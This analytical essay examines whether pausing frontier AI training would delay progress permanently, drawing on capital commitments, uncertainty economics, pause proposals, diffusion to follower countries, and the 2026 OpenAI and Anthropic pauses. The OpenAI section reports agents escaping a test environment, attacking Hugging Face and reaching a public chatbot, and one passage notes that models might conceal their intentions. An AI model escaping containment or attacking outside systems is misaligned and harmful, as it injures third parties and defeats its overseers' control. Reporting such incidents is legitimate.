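Better models attract more paying users. The revenue, and the prospect of more, persuades companies and investors to build data centres, and the added compute helps developers train still better models. Suppose this loop is the only source of progress. Let X stand for the whole state of the industry, including its best models, revenue, chips and methods. Then:

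monthly change in X = F(X)

F is the rule that turns the industry's present state, X, into next month's progress. F doesn't depend on the date, so if a pause holds X still for 12 months, the industry restarts where it stopped and goes through the same states in the same order. Every later model, sale and data centre arrives 12 months late, and this delay is permanent even if nobody loses any skill and no investor panics.

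The delay would be permanent only if AI progress funded all of its own inputs and the pause froze all of them. In Gan's model, compute grows independently of AI progress, so the first condition fails and the delay fades. The second condition is also doubtful, because businesses would keep finding uses for existing models, so revenue could grow without new ones.

But current revenue does not cover the build-out. Microsoft's AI revenue passed an annual rate of $37 billion in spring 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans*), while the company expects to spend about $170 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026. The comparison is rough because some of that spending supports products that Microsoft doesn't count as AI. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third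 quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026.

According to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, now have negative free cash flow. They spend more than their businesses bring in, even though both are among the most profitable companies in history. They have to cover the gap with savings or outside finance, which investors will supply only if they expect future growth to repay it. If a pause lowered those expectations, spending on chips could fall while revenue from existing models was still rising.

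### How long orders bind

Companies could not cut their spending immediately, because they have signed contracts that commit them for years ahead. Stanciuc reports a Bloomberg estimate that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly for AI. About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years.

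Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, sets out when some of the payments fall due, using company filings for 30 September 2026:

| Company | Purchase commitments | Due soon | Share due soon | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $213 billion within 12 months | 23% | $131 billion |
| Meta | $455 billion | $167 billion by the end of 2027 | 37% | $356 billion |
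| Amazon (property and equipment) | $160 billion | $78 billion by the end of 2027 | 49% | $165 billion |

The rows are not comparable because each company counts differently. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, and for some long-term contracts it counts the maximum it might have to pay. Amazon counts only the minimum where prices vary, and leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel.

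Alphabet's payments due within a year slightly exceed its planned capital spending for 2026, though they also cover energy and other purchases. Amazon has contracted for only $64 billion of property and equipment in 2027, less than a third of the $220 billion it expects to spend this year. Contracts would therefore sustain much of the spending in the first year of a pause, but they do not guarantee continued growth. If chip sales stayed flat, the world's stock of chips would still fall behind trend.

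Contracts for buildings and power last longer than orders for chips. Alphabet's energy agreements run for three to 26 years and generally require it to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Meta's lease on its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana begins in 2029, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Wall Street Journal analysis. Meta has committed to only four years, with options to extend to 20, but it has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves early. After a long pause, developers might have plenty of buildings and electricity but too few modern chips to use them.

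Chipmakers have made commitments too. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres, which was 110% more than a year earlier. Its supply commitments have risen to $390 billion (Schilling, *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*), and the total is $540 billion when commitments to customers are included (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so its production costs were about $29 billion in the quarter, and the supply commitments equal more than three years of production at that pace. If orders fell, Nvidia would have a strong reason to cut prices and keep selling, so chips might continue to accumulate even as spending on them declined.

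### Why firms postpone what they cannot undo

Much of the spending that contracts don't cover is hard to reverse. A company that builds a data centre it turns out not to need can recover only part of the cost. So when the future is unclear, a company may do better to wait before building, even if the investment looks profitable.

Suppose a developer can build a $10 billion data centre now or a year from now. The data centre will be worth $15 billion if frontier training resumes soon and $7 billion if the pause continues, and the two are equally likely. Its expected value is $11 billion, so building now yields an expected profit of $1 billion. If the developer waits a year to find out, it can build only in the good case. That gives it a 50% chance of a $5 billion profit, worth about $2.3 billion today at 10% interest, so it waits.

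The result changes if the data centre could make enough money without frontier training. If serving customers alone made it worth $10 billion in a long pause, building now would yield an expected $2.5 billion, slightly more than waiting. The developer would then order the chips before knowing how long the pause would last.

In *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, Bloom (2009) measured how sudden uncertainty affects a whole economy. He identified 17 jumps in the volatility of American share prices, including those after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and traced what followed in monthly data from 1962 to 2008. Industrial production fell by about 1% within four months, began to rebound from the seventh month, and later rose above its trend for a while. A rise in interest rates had a much more persistent effect, lowering production by as much as 0.7% over the following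 two years.

Bloom then built a model of firms that find it costly to reverse their hiring and investment. Each firm hires or invests only when business is good enough, and cuts back only when it is bad enough. Between these thresholds it does nothing. Higher uncertainty moves the thresholds apart, so more firms fall between them. In the simulations, uncertainty roughly doubles and then fades, with a half-life of two months. Output falls by 1–2% in about three months, then returns to trend after about six as firms do the hiring and investment they had put off.

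Ordinary incentives have little effect on investment while uncertainty lasts. In the model, interest rates would have to fall by seven percentage points to keep firms as willing to invest as before. A government that wanted companies to keep ordering chips through an uncertain pause might therefore need very large subsidies.

Bloom's results suggest that a few months of confusion about a pause would do little lasting harm to investment. But the rebound he finds depends on the uncertainty going away. He calculates that permanently higher uncertainty makes firms more cautious than a temporary rise of the same size. A pause would also be bad news, because it would postpone the revenue from better models, and bad news depresses activity for longer than uncertainty does.

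Uncertainty can also encourage investment. Bloom lists growth options as one possible reason in a set of lecture slides. A company that can lose only what it puts in, but might gain far more, may find a gamble more attractive when outcomes vary widely. During a pause, a developer might buy chips to be the first to train when the rules changed. This would be most tempting if the pause could end suddenly and the first company to restart could expect a large advantage.

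### Fixed, conditional and open-ended pauses

A fixed end date removes most of the uncertainty if people believe it. Companies can plan data centres to open when training resumes, and a two-year construction project may need no change for a six-month pause. Buyers would still have a reason to delay some chip purchases, since better chips would be available by the end date. But factories could not deliver a year's worth of chips in the final month, so many buyers would have to take delivery earlier.

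If a pause ends when companies meet a condition, the effect depends on how well they can predict when they will meet it. A requirement for better security, with a published test, gives them a target and lets them estimate how long it will take to reach. A requirement to show that a new model is safe is much harder to plan around if nobody agrees on what would count as proof.

An open-ended pause gives companies the least reason to invest in training. Every month they can learn something that changes the odds of a restart, so they continue to have a reason to wait. Chip orders would come to depend on how much money the chips could make running existing models.

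Debate over a pause can create uncertainty before any pause begins. Bloom notes that in November 2001 the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee named a debate in Congress over investment tax incentives as a key uncertainty for investment. He suggests that governments may sometimes do better to act decisively, even if they occasionally get it wrong, than to deliberate at length. A year of argument over whether to pause AI training could delay chip orders even if governments decided against a pause.

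### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four ways for the US government to slow frontier development:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies publish. About 5% would remain for making models more capable.
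3. A limit on the AI used for AI research, for example only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors with access to the companies.

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and move towards the harder ones, choosing either the second or the third but not both. Only the first option is a full pause. It would stop most capability research as well as large training runs, because experiments also need compute.

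Requiring companies to serve customers would replace research, which costs money now, with sales, which bring in revenue. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025. If a similar company moved all its compute to customers, and its chips grew 2.6-fold over the next year, as the world's total recently has, it would have 5.2 times as much compute to sell. If it sold all of that compute, it could cut its prices by four fifths and still bring in as much revenue as before.

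Demand seems plentiful for now. In the spring, Google Cloud had more than $460 billion of signed orders still to fill, according to Ehsan. In October, Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth, which Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, links to demand for AI. But some cloud customers are AI developers, who would need less computing power if they could not train new models. Customers might also pay less for ageing models once competitors offered equally good ones.

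If revenue did hold up, the delay would be much shorter. Suppose a one-year pause stopped all capability research, and methods normally become three times as efficient each year. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the delay after the first full training run would be about 6.4 months, by the formula given earlier for chips and methods. It would be about eight months with flat chip sales and the full 12 with no new chips.

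The customer requirement would also leave some room for preparation. The AI Futures Project expects that engineers would keep making models cheaper to run, and that companies might stockpile training data for later. Its second option suggests banning companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside, so that serving customers doesn't become a hidden form of research. The ban would remove one of the feedback loops that normally help improve the next model, even while revenue continued.

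Under the second option, progress would slow without stopping. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, bringing the effective total to 10%. In Gan's scenario, half of the compute normally goes to capability research, so this would be a fivefold cut. With his exponent of 0.5, research would slow to about 45% of its normal speed, and the delay would at first grow by a little over half a month per month. Lifting the rule would immediately reverse the cut and make research 2.2 times as fast as the day before.

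An international pause could instead reduce revenue. The AI Futures Project thinks that, without preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily because they could not quickly verify how other countries were using theirs. Companies would then lose revenue as well as research, and the industry would come much closer to the frozen loop in the equation. With good verification, companies could keep running their chips and earning money from them.

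### Researchers who leave or change field

A company that stops hiring shrinks even if it dismisses nobody. Bloom's model assumes that 10% of workers leave each year, which he considers cautious because the rate in American data is 15–25%. After two years without hiring, a company would keep 81% of its staff if 10% left each year, or 64% if 20% did. If research capacity normally doubles every year and fell in proportion to staff, losing 36% of staff would add almost eight months to the delay for as long as the company remained understaffed.

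Staff might leave faster than that if the most interesting work had stopped. Their departures would matter most if they included the leading scientists, as they did at German universities after 1933.

People who moved to other teams in the same company could return to frontier research within weeks. Under the second of the four options, a quarter of the compute would go to safety research, which would let many researchers keep working with large models and stay in practice. Researchers who founded companies or moved into finance would be harder to bring back, and students who had chosen another subject would need years of training.

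A known end date would also help AI companies keep their staff, much as the expectation of being called back helped American workers in 2020. A company could offer staff a bonus for staying until training restarts, but only if it had some idea when that would be. Revenue from customers would let it keep paying salaries in the meantime.

### Sudden repeal and rising ceilings

In his AI Impacts essay on overhang, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if developers can catch up, and only if the limit ends suddenly or they find a way around it. The limit could end suddenly, he writes, if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or the government changes its mind, perhaps after a surprising advance by a foreign rival.

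Developers could resume training faster after some of these endings than others. If a law had a known expiry date, they could prepare a training run in advance and start it as soon as the law expired. After an unexpected court ruling, they might need months to design the run and free up chips. A company that had sold most of its compute to customers under contract could not take it all back at once.

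Raising the ceiling on training compute in steps after a pause would spread out the jump in compute. Suppose frontier training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, roughly its recent rate, and a two-year pause keeps it flat. At the end of the pause, developers would need 25 times as much compute to return to trend. The table shows how far behind trend their largest permitted training run would be, assuming they always had enough chips to reach the ceiling.

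| Rule after a two-year pause | Delay in training compute after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate repeal | none | none |
| Ceiling rises 25-fold a year | 12 months | none |
| Ceiling rises fivefold a year | 24 months | 24 months |
| Ceiling rises threefold a year | 28 months | 32 months |

If permitted compute rises 25-fold a year, it grows by 31% a month, compared with a normal 14%, and reaches trend after two years, but if it rises fivefold a year, it never catches up. The rule then makes the delay permanent, even if the economics of chips and research would have allowed compute to return to trend. Capabilities could still recover a little if developers found better methods while they waited.

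A government can therefore choose between a fast recovery and a smooth one, as long as it keeps control of the ceiling. That may be difficult, because each increase gives companies a chance to lobby for a larger one, and foreign competition could lead the government to raise the ceiling over ten weeks instead of ten years.

### Could fear of a jump make a pause indefinite?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that the overhang could keep a pause from ending at all. Governments that expected the jump might extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger, or lift the restrictions very slowly.

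He also thought that temporary moratoria on AI would tend to continue by default. AI systems might conceal their intentions even under close examination, so companies might be unable for decades to prove that a new model was safe. He saw a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

Barnett cited precedents in which a moratorium became lasting policy. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to the 1963 treaty, and many countries have kept their bans on human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power industry for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Other moratoria ended quickly, including the one on recombinant DNA.

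These cases show that temporary bans can last, but no country seems to have kept one because it feared the technology would jump ahead once the ban ended. Governments kept the test ban because of fallout and the arms race, and the cloning bans mostly for ethical reasons.

Barnett's critics replied that a pause could end without a jump or a permanent ban if governments allowed particular kinds of AI as experts learned to use them safely, while restricting others. Barnett believed that an indefinite pause would need something close to a global police state, since cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make dangerous models easier to train every year. Another critic thought that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting that.

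Foreign competition makes an indefinite pause by one country even less likely. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, and expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Barnett's argument is more plausible for an international agreement, which could last for years while chips accumulated.

Even then, the fear of a jump would depend on investment. If companies believed the pause would never end, they would stop buying chips for future training, and the overhang would grow more slowly. It would keep growing quickly only if existing models earned enough to pay for new chips. That revenue would help capabilities return to trend, but by adding to the overhang it could also make governments more reluctant to end the pause.

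## Earlier interruptions in AI, and pauses by only one company or country

No rule or agreement has ever stopped frontier training everywhere at once, but there have been partial interruptions, most of which affected a single input, company or country. Slow hardware held back neural networks for decades, growth in the largest pretraining runs slowed in 2024 and 2025, the United States has restricted China's supply of chips since 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026.

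### Neural networks before 2012

The usual way of training neural networks existed long before it became successful. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each of a network's values to reduce its errors. Three years later, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread about 5% of new digits.

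Harder problems needed far more computing power than researchers had. For most of the next two decades, other methods did better on most tasks, and only a small group kept working on neural networks. Meanwhile, sales to video game players paid for the development of faster graphics chips. In 2007, Nvidia released software that made it much easier to use these chips for other calculations. Two years later, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that graphics chips could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

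The breakthrough came in 2012 at ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2011 the winner's error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, cut it to 15.3%, while the runner-up's rate was 26.2%. At the 2011 pace, that improvement would have taken more than four years. AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics chips made for gamers. On an ordinary processor, training might have taken a year or more.

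This is the nearest thing to an overhang in AI's history, since people outside the field had paid for the hardware it lacked. But AlexNet also used new training methods and a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs that didn't exist until a few years earlier. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network to see what had changed. It trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop. With the same data and a network of about the same size, modern methods cut its errors by about 60%. Larger gains needed more data and computing power.

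The case suggests that an overhang can go unused for several years. Researchers could have trained something like AlexNet that much earlier, but few of them expected it to work. AI companies would not have that doubt after a pause, and they would know how many chips were available. The case also can't show a return to trend, because neural networks had no earlier trend.

### The pretraining lull of 2024–25

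For years, each of OpenAI's main GPT models used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed about 10^27 calculations to continue that pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes the lull to two temporary limits. The first was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 calculations would have occupied around half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Only one data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was thought large enough to hold the whole run.

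The second limit was economic. Developers had found that training an existing model to reason through problems step by step gave comparable gains, for a time, at a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025, and a reasoning model was the quickest way.

Many people at the time thought that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" just as governments were drafting laws that assumed it was the path to more capable AI. xAI's Grok 4 seemed to support this view because it had more pretraining than any other model but was not clearly better than smaller ones. Transformer reports another explanation, that xAI lacked the better algorithms its rivals had found through experiments.

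Pretraining compute probably fell well behind its earlier trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations. At fivefold growth a year, pretraining compute would have reached 10^27 around August 2025. You did not expect another pretraining run of that size until 2027, and developers publish too little about their models to show whether pretraining has recovered faster than he expected. Even a model that large released in January 2027 would be 17 months late, with only a tenth of the compute the trend implied for that month. Total training compute fell less far behind, because the later stages of training used more and more of it.

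METR's time horizons doubled faster in 2025 than in 2024 even though pretraining had stalled, so by that measure capabilities did not fall behind. They might have grown even faster if developers had had enough chips to scale up both kinds of training.

The lull is therefore good evidence that developers can replace one input with another, but almost no evidence about whether capabilities return to trend after a delay, because they never fell behind. A law that limited only pretraining in 2024 would have had little effect on progress over the following year. But developers had a substitute largely by luck. Reasoning was a new technique with many easy improvements left, and they may not have another one ready the next time an input runs short.

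### Export controls and China's lag

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia then designed slower chips for the Chinese market, but the government restricted those a year later and has loosened and tightened the rules several times since. Chinese developers have also used chips they already owned, rented computing power abroad and bought domestic or smuggled chips. The controls therefore slowed the growth of their compute but did not stop it.

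DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a slower type of chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the export rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

If compute alone determined capability, Chinese models should be far behind American ones. Suppose Chinese developers had a tenth as much compute as their American rivals, and both groups' compute grew 2.6-fold a year. The Chinese stock of chips would then be about 29 months behind. In Gan's model of a single developer, the delay in capabilities would also eventually approach 29 months.

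The measured lag is much shorter. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Dario Amodei, who supports export controls, wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

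These figures are too imprecise to show whether the lag has recently grown. One of the shortest gaps came in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post has the plausible impression that Chinese companies have since begun to fall behind because American ones have made their models harder to distil.

A follower can advance through its own research or through diffusion, which includes reading papers, studying open models, hiring people who know how something works and training on a rival's outputs. Research and diffusion probably both help explain why China's lag is so short. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of training on their models' outputs. Even learning that something is possible can save years of work. OpenAI hid o1's detailed reasoning, but everyone could see that the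 approach worked. DeepSeek then developed its own training method and published it, so other developers could learn from it.

### How long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* puts own research and diffusion into one equation for a country that is behind:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's, and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month. Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead, because there is a lot to copy, and it stops when the follower catches up. If the leader halts, the follower's progress slows as the gap shrinks.

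In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader and initially gets about 81% of its progress from diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Once the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements of China or any other follower. Gan chose the parameters to reproduce those judgements, and the 81% follows from that choice.

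The result is easier to check if the speed of the follower's own research is constant. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. Then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

A follower that was keeping pace six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up must have a u of about 3.9, which means that 80% of its progress came from diffusion. It covers a little over four of the six months of progress between it and the leader in the first six months after the halt, and the rest in the next six. A small change in the estimated lag changes the share from diffusion considerably. If the original lag were four months and catching up still took 12, the share would be 94%, so almost all of the follower's progress came from copying. With a lag of eight months, it would be 58%, so copying and the follower's own research contributed similar amounts.

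As a rough estimate from the same formula, restrictions that halved either the speed of the follower's own research or the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up from 12 months to about 16. With Gan's exponent of 0.5, halving the speed of research would require removing three quarters of the follower's research compute.

The share that comes from diffusion also determines how much a pause by one country would delay the world's frontier. Suppose the leading country halts for 24 months and the only other country in the race is six months behind. With the speed of own research held constant, the results are:

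| Follower's progress that came from diffusion | Time to reach the halted leader | Follower's pace after that | Delay of the world's frontier after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | Normal | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months | Half of normal | 16 months |
| 80% | 12 months | A fifth of normal | 22 months |

If the follower does all its own research, the pause delays the world's frontier by only six months, the length of the leader's head start. If the follower has mostly been copying, it runs out of things to copy, and the delay is nearly as long as the pause. The table overstates this second delay, because a real follower would gain chips over two years and might hire the leader's idle researchers. Still, the common claim that a one-sided pause would achieve nothing assumes that rivals can advance the frontier by themselves.

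In Gan's model, a leader that slows down rather than stopping is never overtaken, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In his scenario, that research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, comparing the two at the same capability and date. The leader's advantage would still shrink, so any complete stop later would have to be shorter to keep the lead.

An American pause of this kind is unlikely for now. In September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He does want companies to slow down.

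### When one company pauses

American companies are much closer to one another than the two countries in Gan's scenario. They have similar amounts of compute and do most of their own research, so they rely less on diffusion. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up 4.4 months after the leader halts. If the leading company stopped, a rival two or three months behind would probably pass it within a few months. This would delay the world's frontier by at most about that long, and not at all if the company that stopped wasn't the leader.

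A company that paused alone would fall behind its rivals, but it could then learn from them. Suppose it pauses for six months and then does its own research as fast as they do. If diffusion closed 10.6% of the gap each month, as in Gan's scenario, half of the six-month delay would disappear in six and a half months, and less than two months of it would remain after a year. The company could not catch up this way if all its rivals had paused too.

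Diffusion between companies could be slower than that, because they guard their best methods. As Abramovitz found for countries, not every company that falls behind can use the opportunity to catch up. A company that had lost customers during its pause would have less money for chips, and one that had lost researchers might struggle to apply what it learned. Some of those researchers would take its methods to rivals, speeding up the companies it was trying to catch.

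### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

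Much of OpenAI's other work continued, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In mid-August, with the largest run still on hold, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). About two weeks later, a few days before 6 September, OpenAI launched its Astra model (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). The episode looks like a mild version of a training-only pause.

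The new safeguards may delay OpenAI for longer than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research compute, the company could do only five sixths as much research with the same chips. At the rate its compute grew in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI would need about seven weeks of growth to make up the loss. Seven weeks is an upper limit, since monitoring covers only some of the work. But the loss will continue for as long as the safeguards do, much as the safety rules for recombinant DNA affected biologists for longer than the moratorium did.

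The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent under test found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models, including inside the company, until it had strengthened its systems. Condon reports that OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

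This pause lasted no more than 11 days. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, without access to the internet, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. News coverage makes the pause look longer because Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, a month after the pause began.

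OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that on 28 September the company delayed the release because the model did not quite meet its safety standard. Such a delay keeps a model from customers but does not affect how capable the company's best model is.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's first pause. In August it said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November it announced that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the values that make up a trained model) and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves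 as intended). ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

How much progress Anthropic loses depends on what it would otherwise have done in those weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, it would lose little. Another points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could slow it down for much longer than six weeks.

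Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models, according to Lotz. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Unlike a pause, the wait recurs with each new model. If each generation depended entirely on help from the one before, the delay would grow by two weeks with each generation. The actual effect should be much smaller, because staff can keep doing research with the previous model during the wait. If Anthropic finished such a model every two months, its researchers would spend a little under a quarter of their time using an older model than they otherwise could.

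No recovery from any of these delays is visible yet. Anthropic's delay has not ended, and the model it affects does not exist. OpenAI's two pauses were so short that ordinary variation between models would hide their effects. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week delay lowers the horizon by about 8%, and a six-week delay lowers it by 23%. METR's estimate for a single model can be off by far more than that, as its wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

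### A test for the current delays

Anthropic's delay is the better one to test, because it is longer and the company announced it before it ended. The most important step is to record a forecast before pretraining starts in January. Anthropic must have had a schedule for the model before it decided to wait. The company could give that schedule to the outside evaluators who now work inside it with access similar to employees', and they could publish it later. The forecast should include:

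- the dates on which Anthropic had planned to start and finish pretraining, and to begin using the model internally;
- the capability it expected on those dates, in METR time horizons and on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- its expected research compute and number of capability researchers over the following year;
- the same capability forecasts under at least two trends, such as continued doubling every 3.6 months and the slower growth that dprkay's one-time jump implies.

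Evaluators should date each model by when its training finished. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, so release dates could suggest a long delay even if training was back on schedule. METR would need to use the same tasks throughout, or run old and new tasks side by side whenever it changed them.

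If pretraining takes about three months, the delayed model should finish it around April 2027. The test should run until at least January 2028, a year after training resumes, so that it includes one or more later generations. The possible results would look like this if the delay stays at six weeks:

| Pattern | The delayed model | Models a year after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate return | Finishes six weeks late but is as capable as the trend implies for that date | On schedule |
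| Gradual catch-up | Finishes six weeks late and is no better than planned | About three weeks late, by Gan's delay formula |
| Constant delay | Finishes six weeks late and is no better than planned | Still six weeks late |
| Growing delay | Finishes more than six weeks late, or is worse than planned | Later still |

Evaluators should apply the same table to the best model from any company, using a separate forecast. If Anthropic stays six weeks behind its schedule while the world's best model is on trend, the delay has lowered the company's rank without slowing the frontier.

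Rivals are an imperfect comparison, however. OpenAI also had pauses in the same half-year. Anthropic's decisions also affect its rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that a company that is ahead accelerates the field. If rivals slow down because Anthropic has, comparing it with them will understate its delay.

The 14-day wait could also distort the result. If Anthropic trains three generations in a year, the waits could add up to six weeks, as much as the original delay. A company that was still six weeks late in January 2028 might have fully recovered from the original delay and then lost another six weeks to the waits. The forecast should include an estimate of the wait's effect, and evaluators should record which model the researchers were using at each date.

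Evaluators could not detect a six-week delay from capability scores alone. To distinguish it from no delay with the usual 95% confidence, they would need a standard error of about three weeks. That would require about two dozen measurements as precise as METR's for Opus 4.6, with independent errors, and Anthropic finishes far fewer frontier models than that in a year. Most of the evidence would have to come from planned and actual dates inside the company. For a six-month pause, two measurements that precise would be enough.
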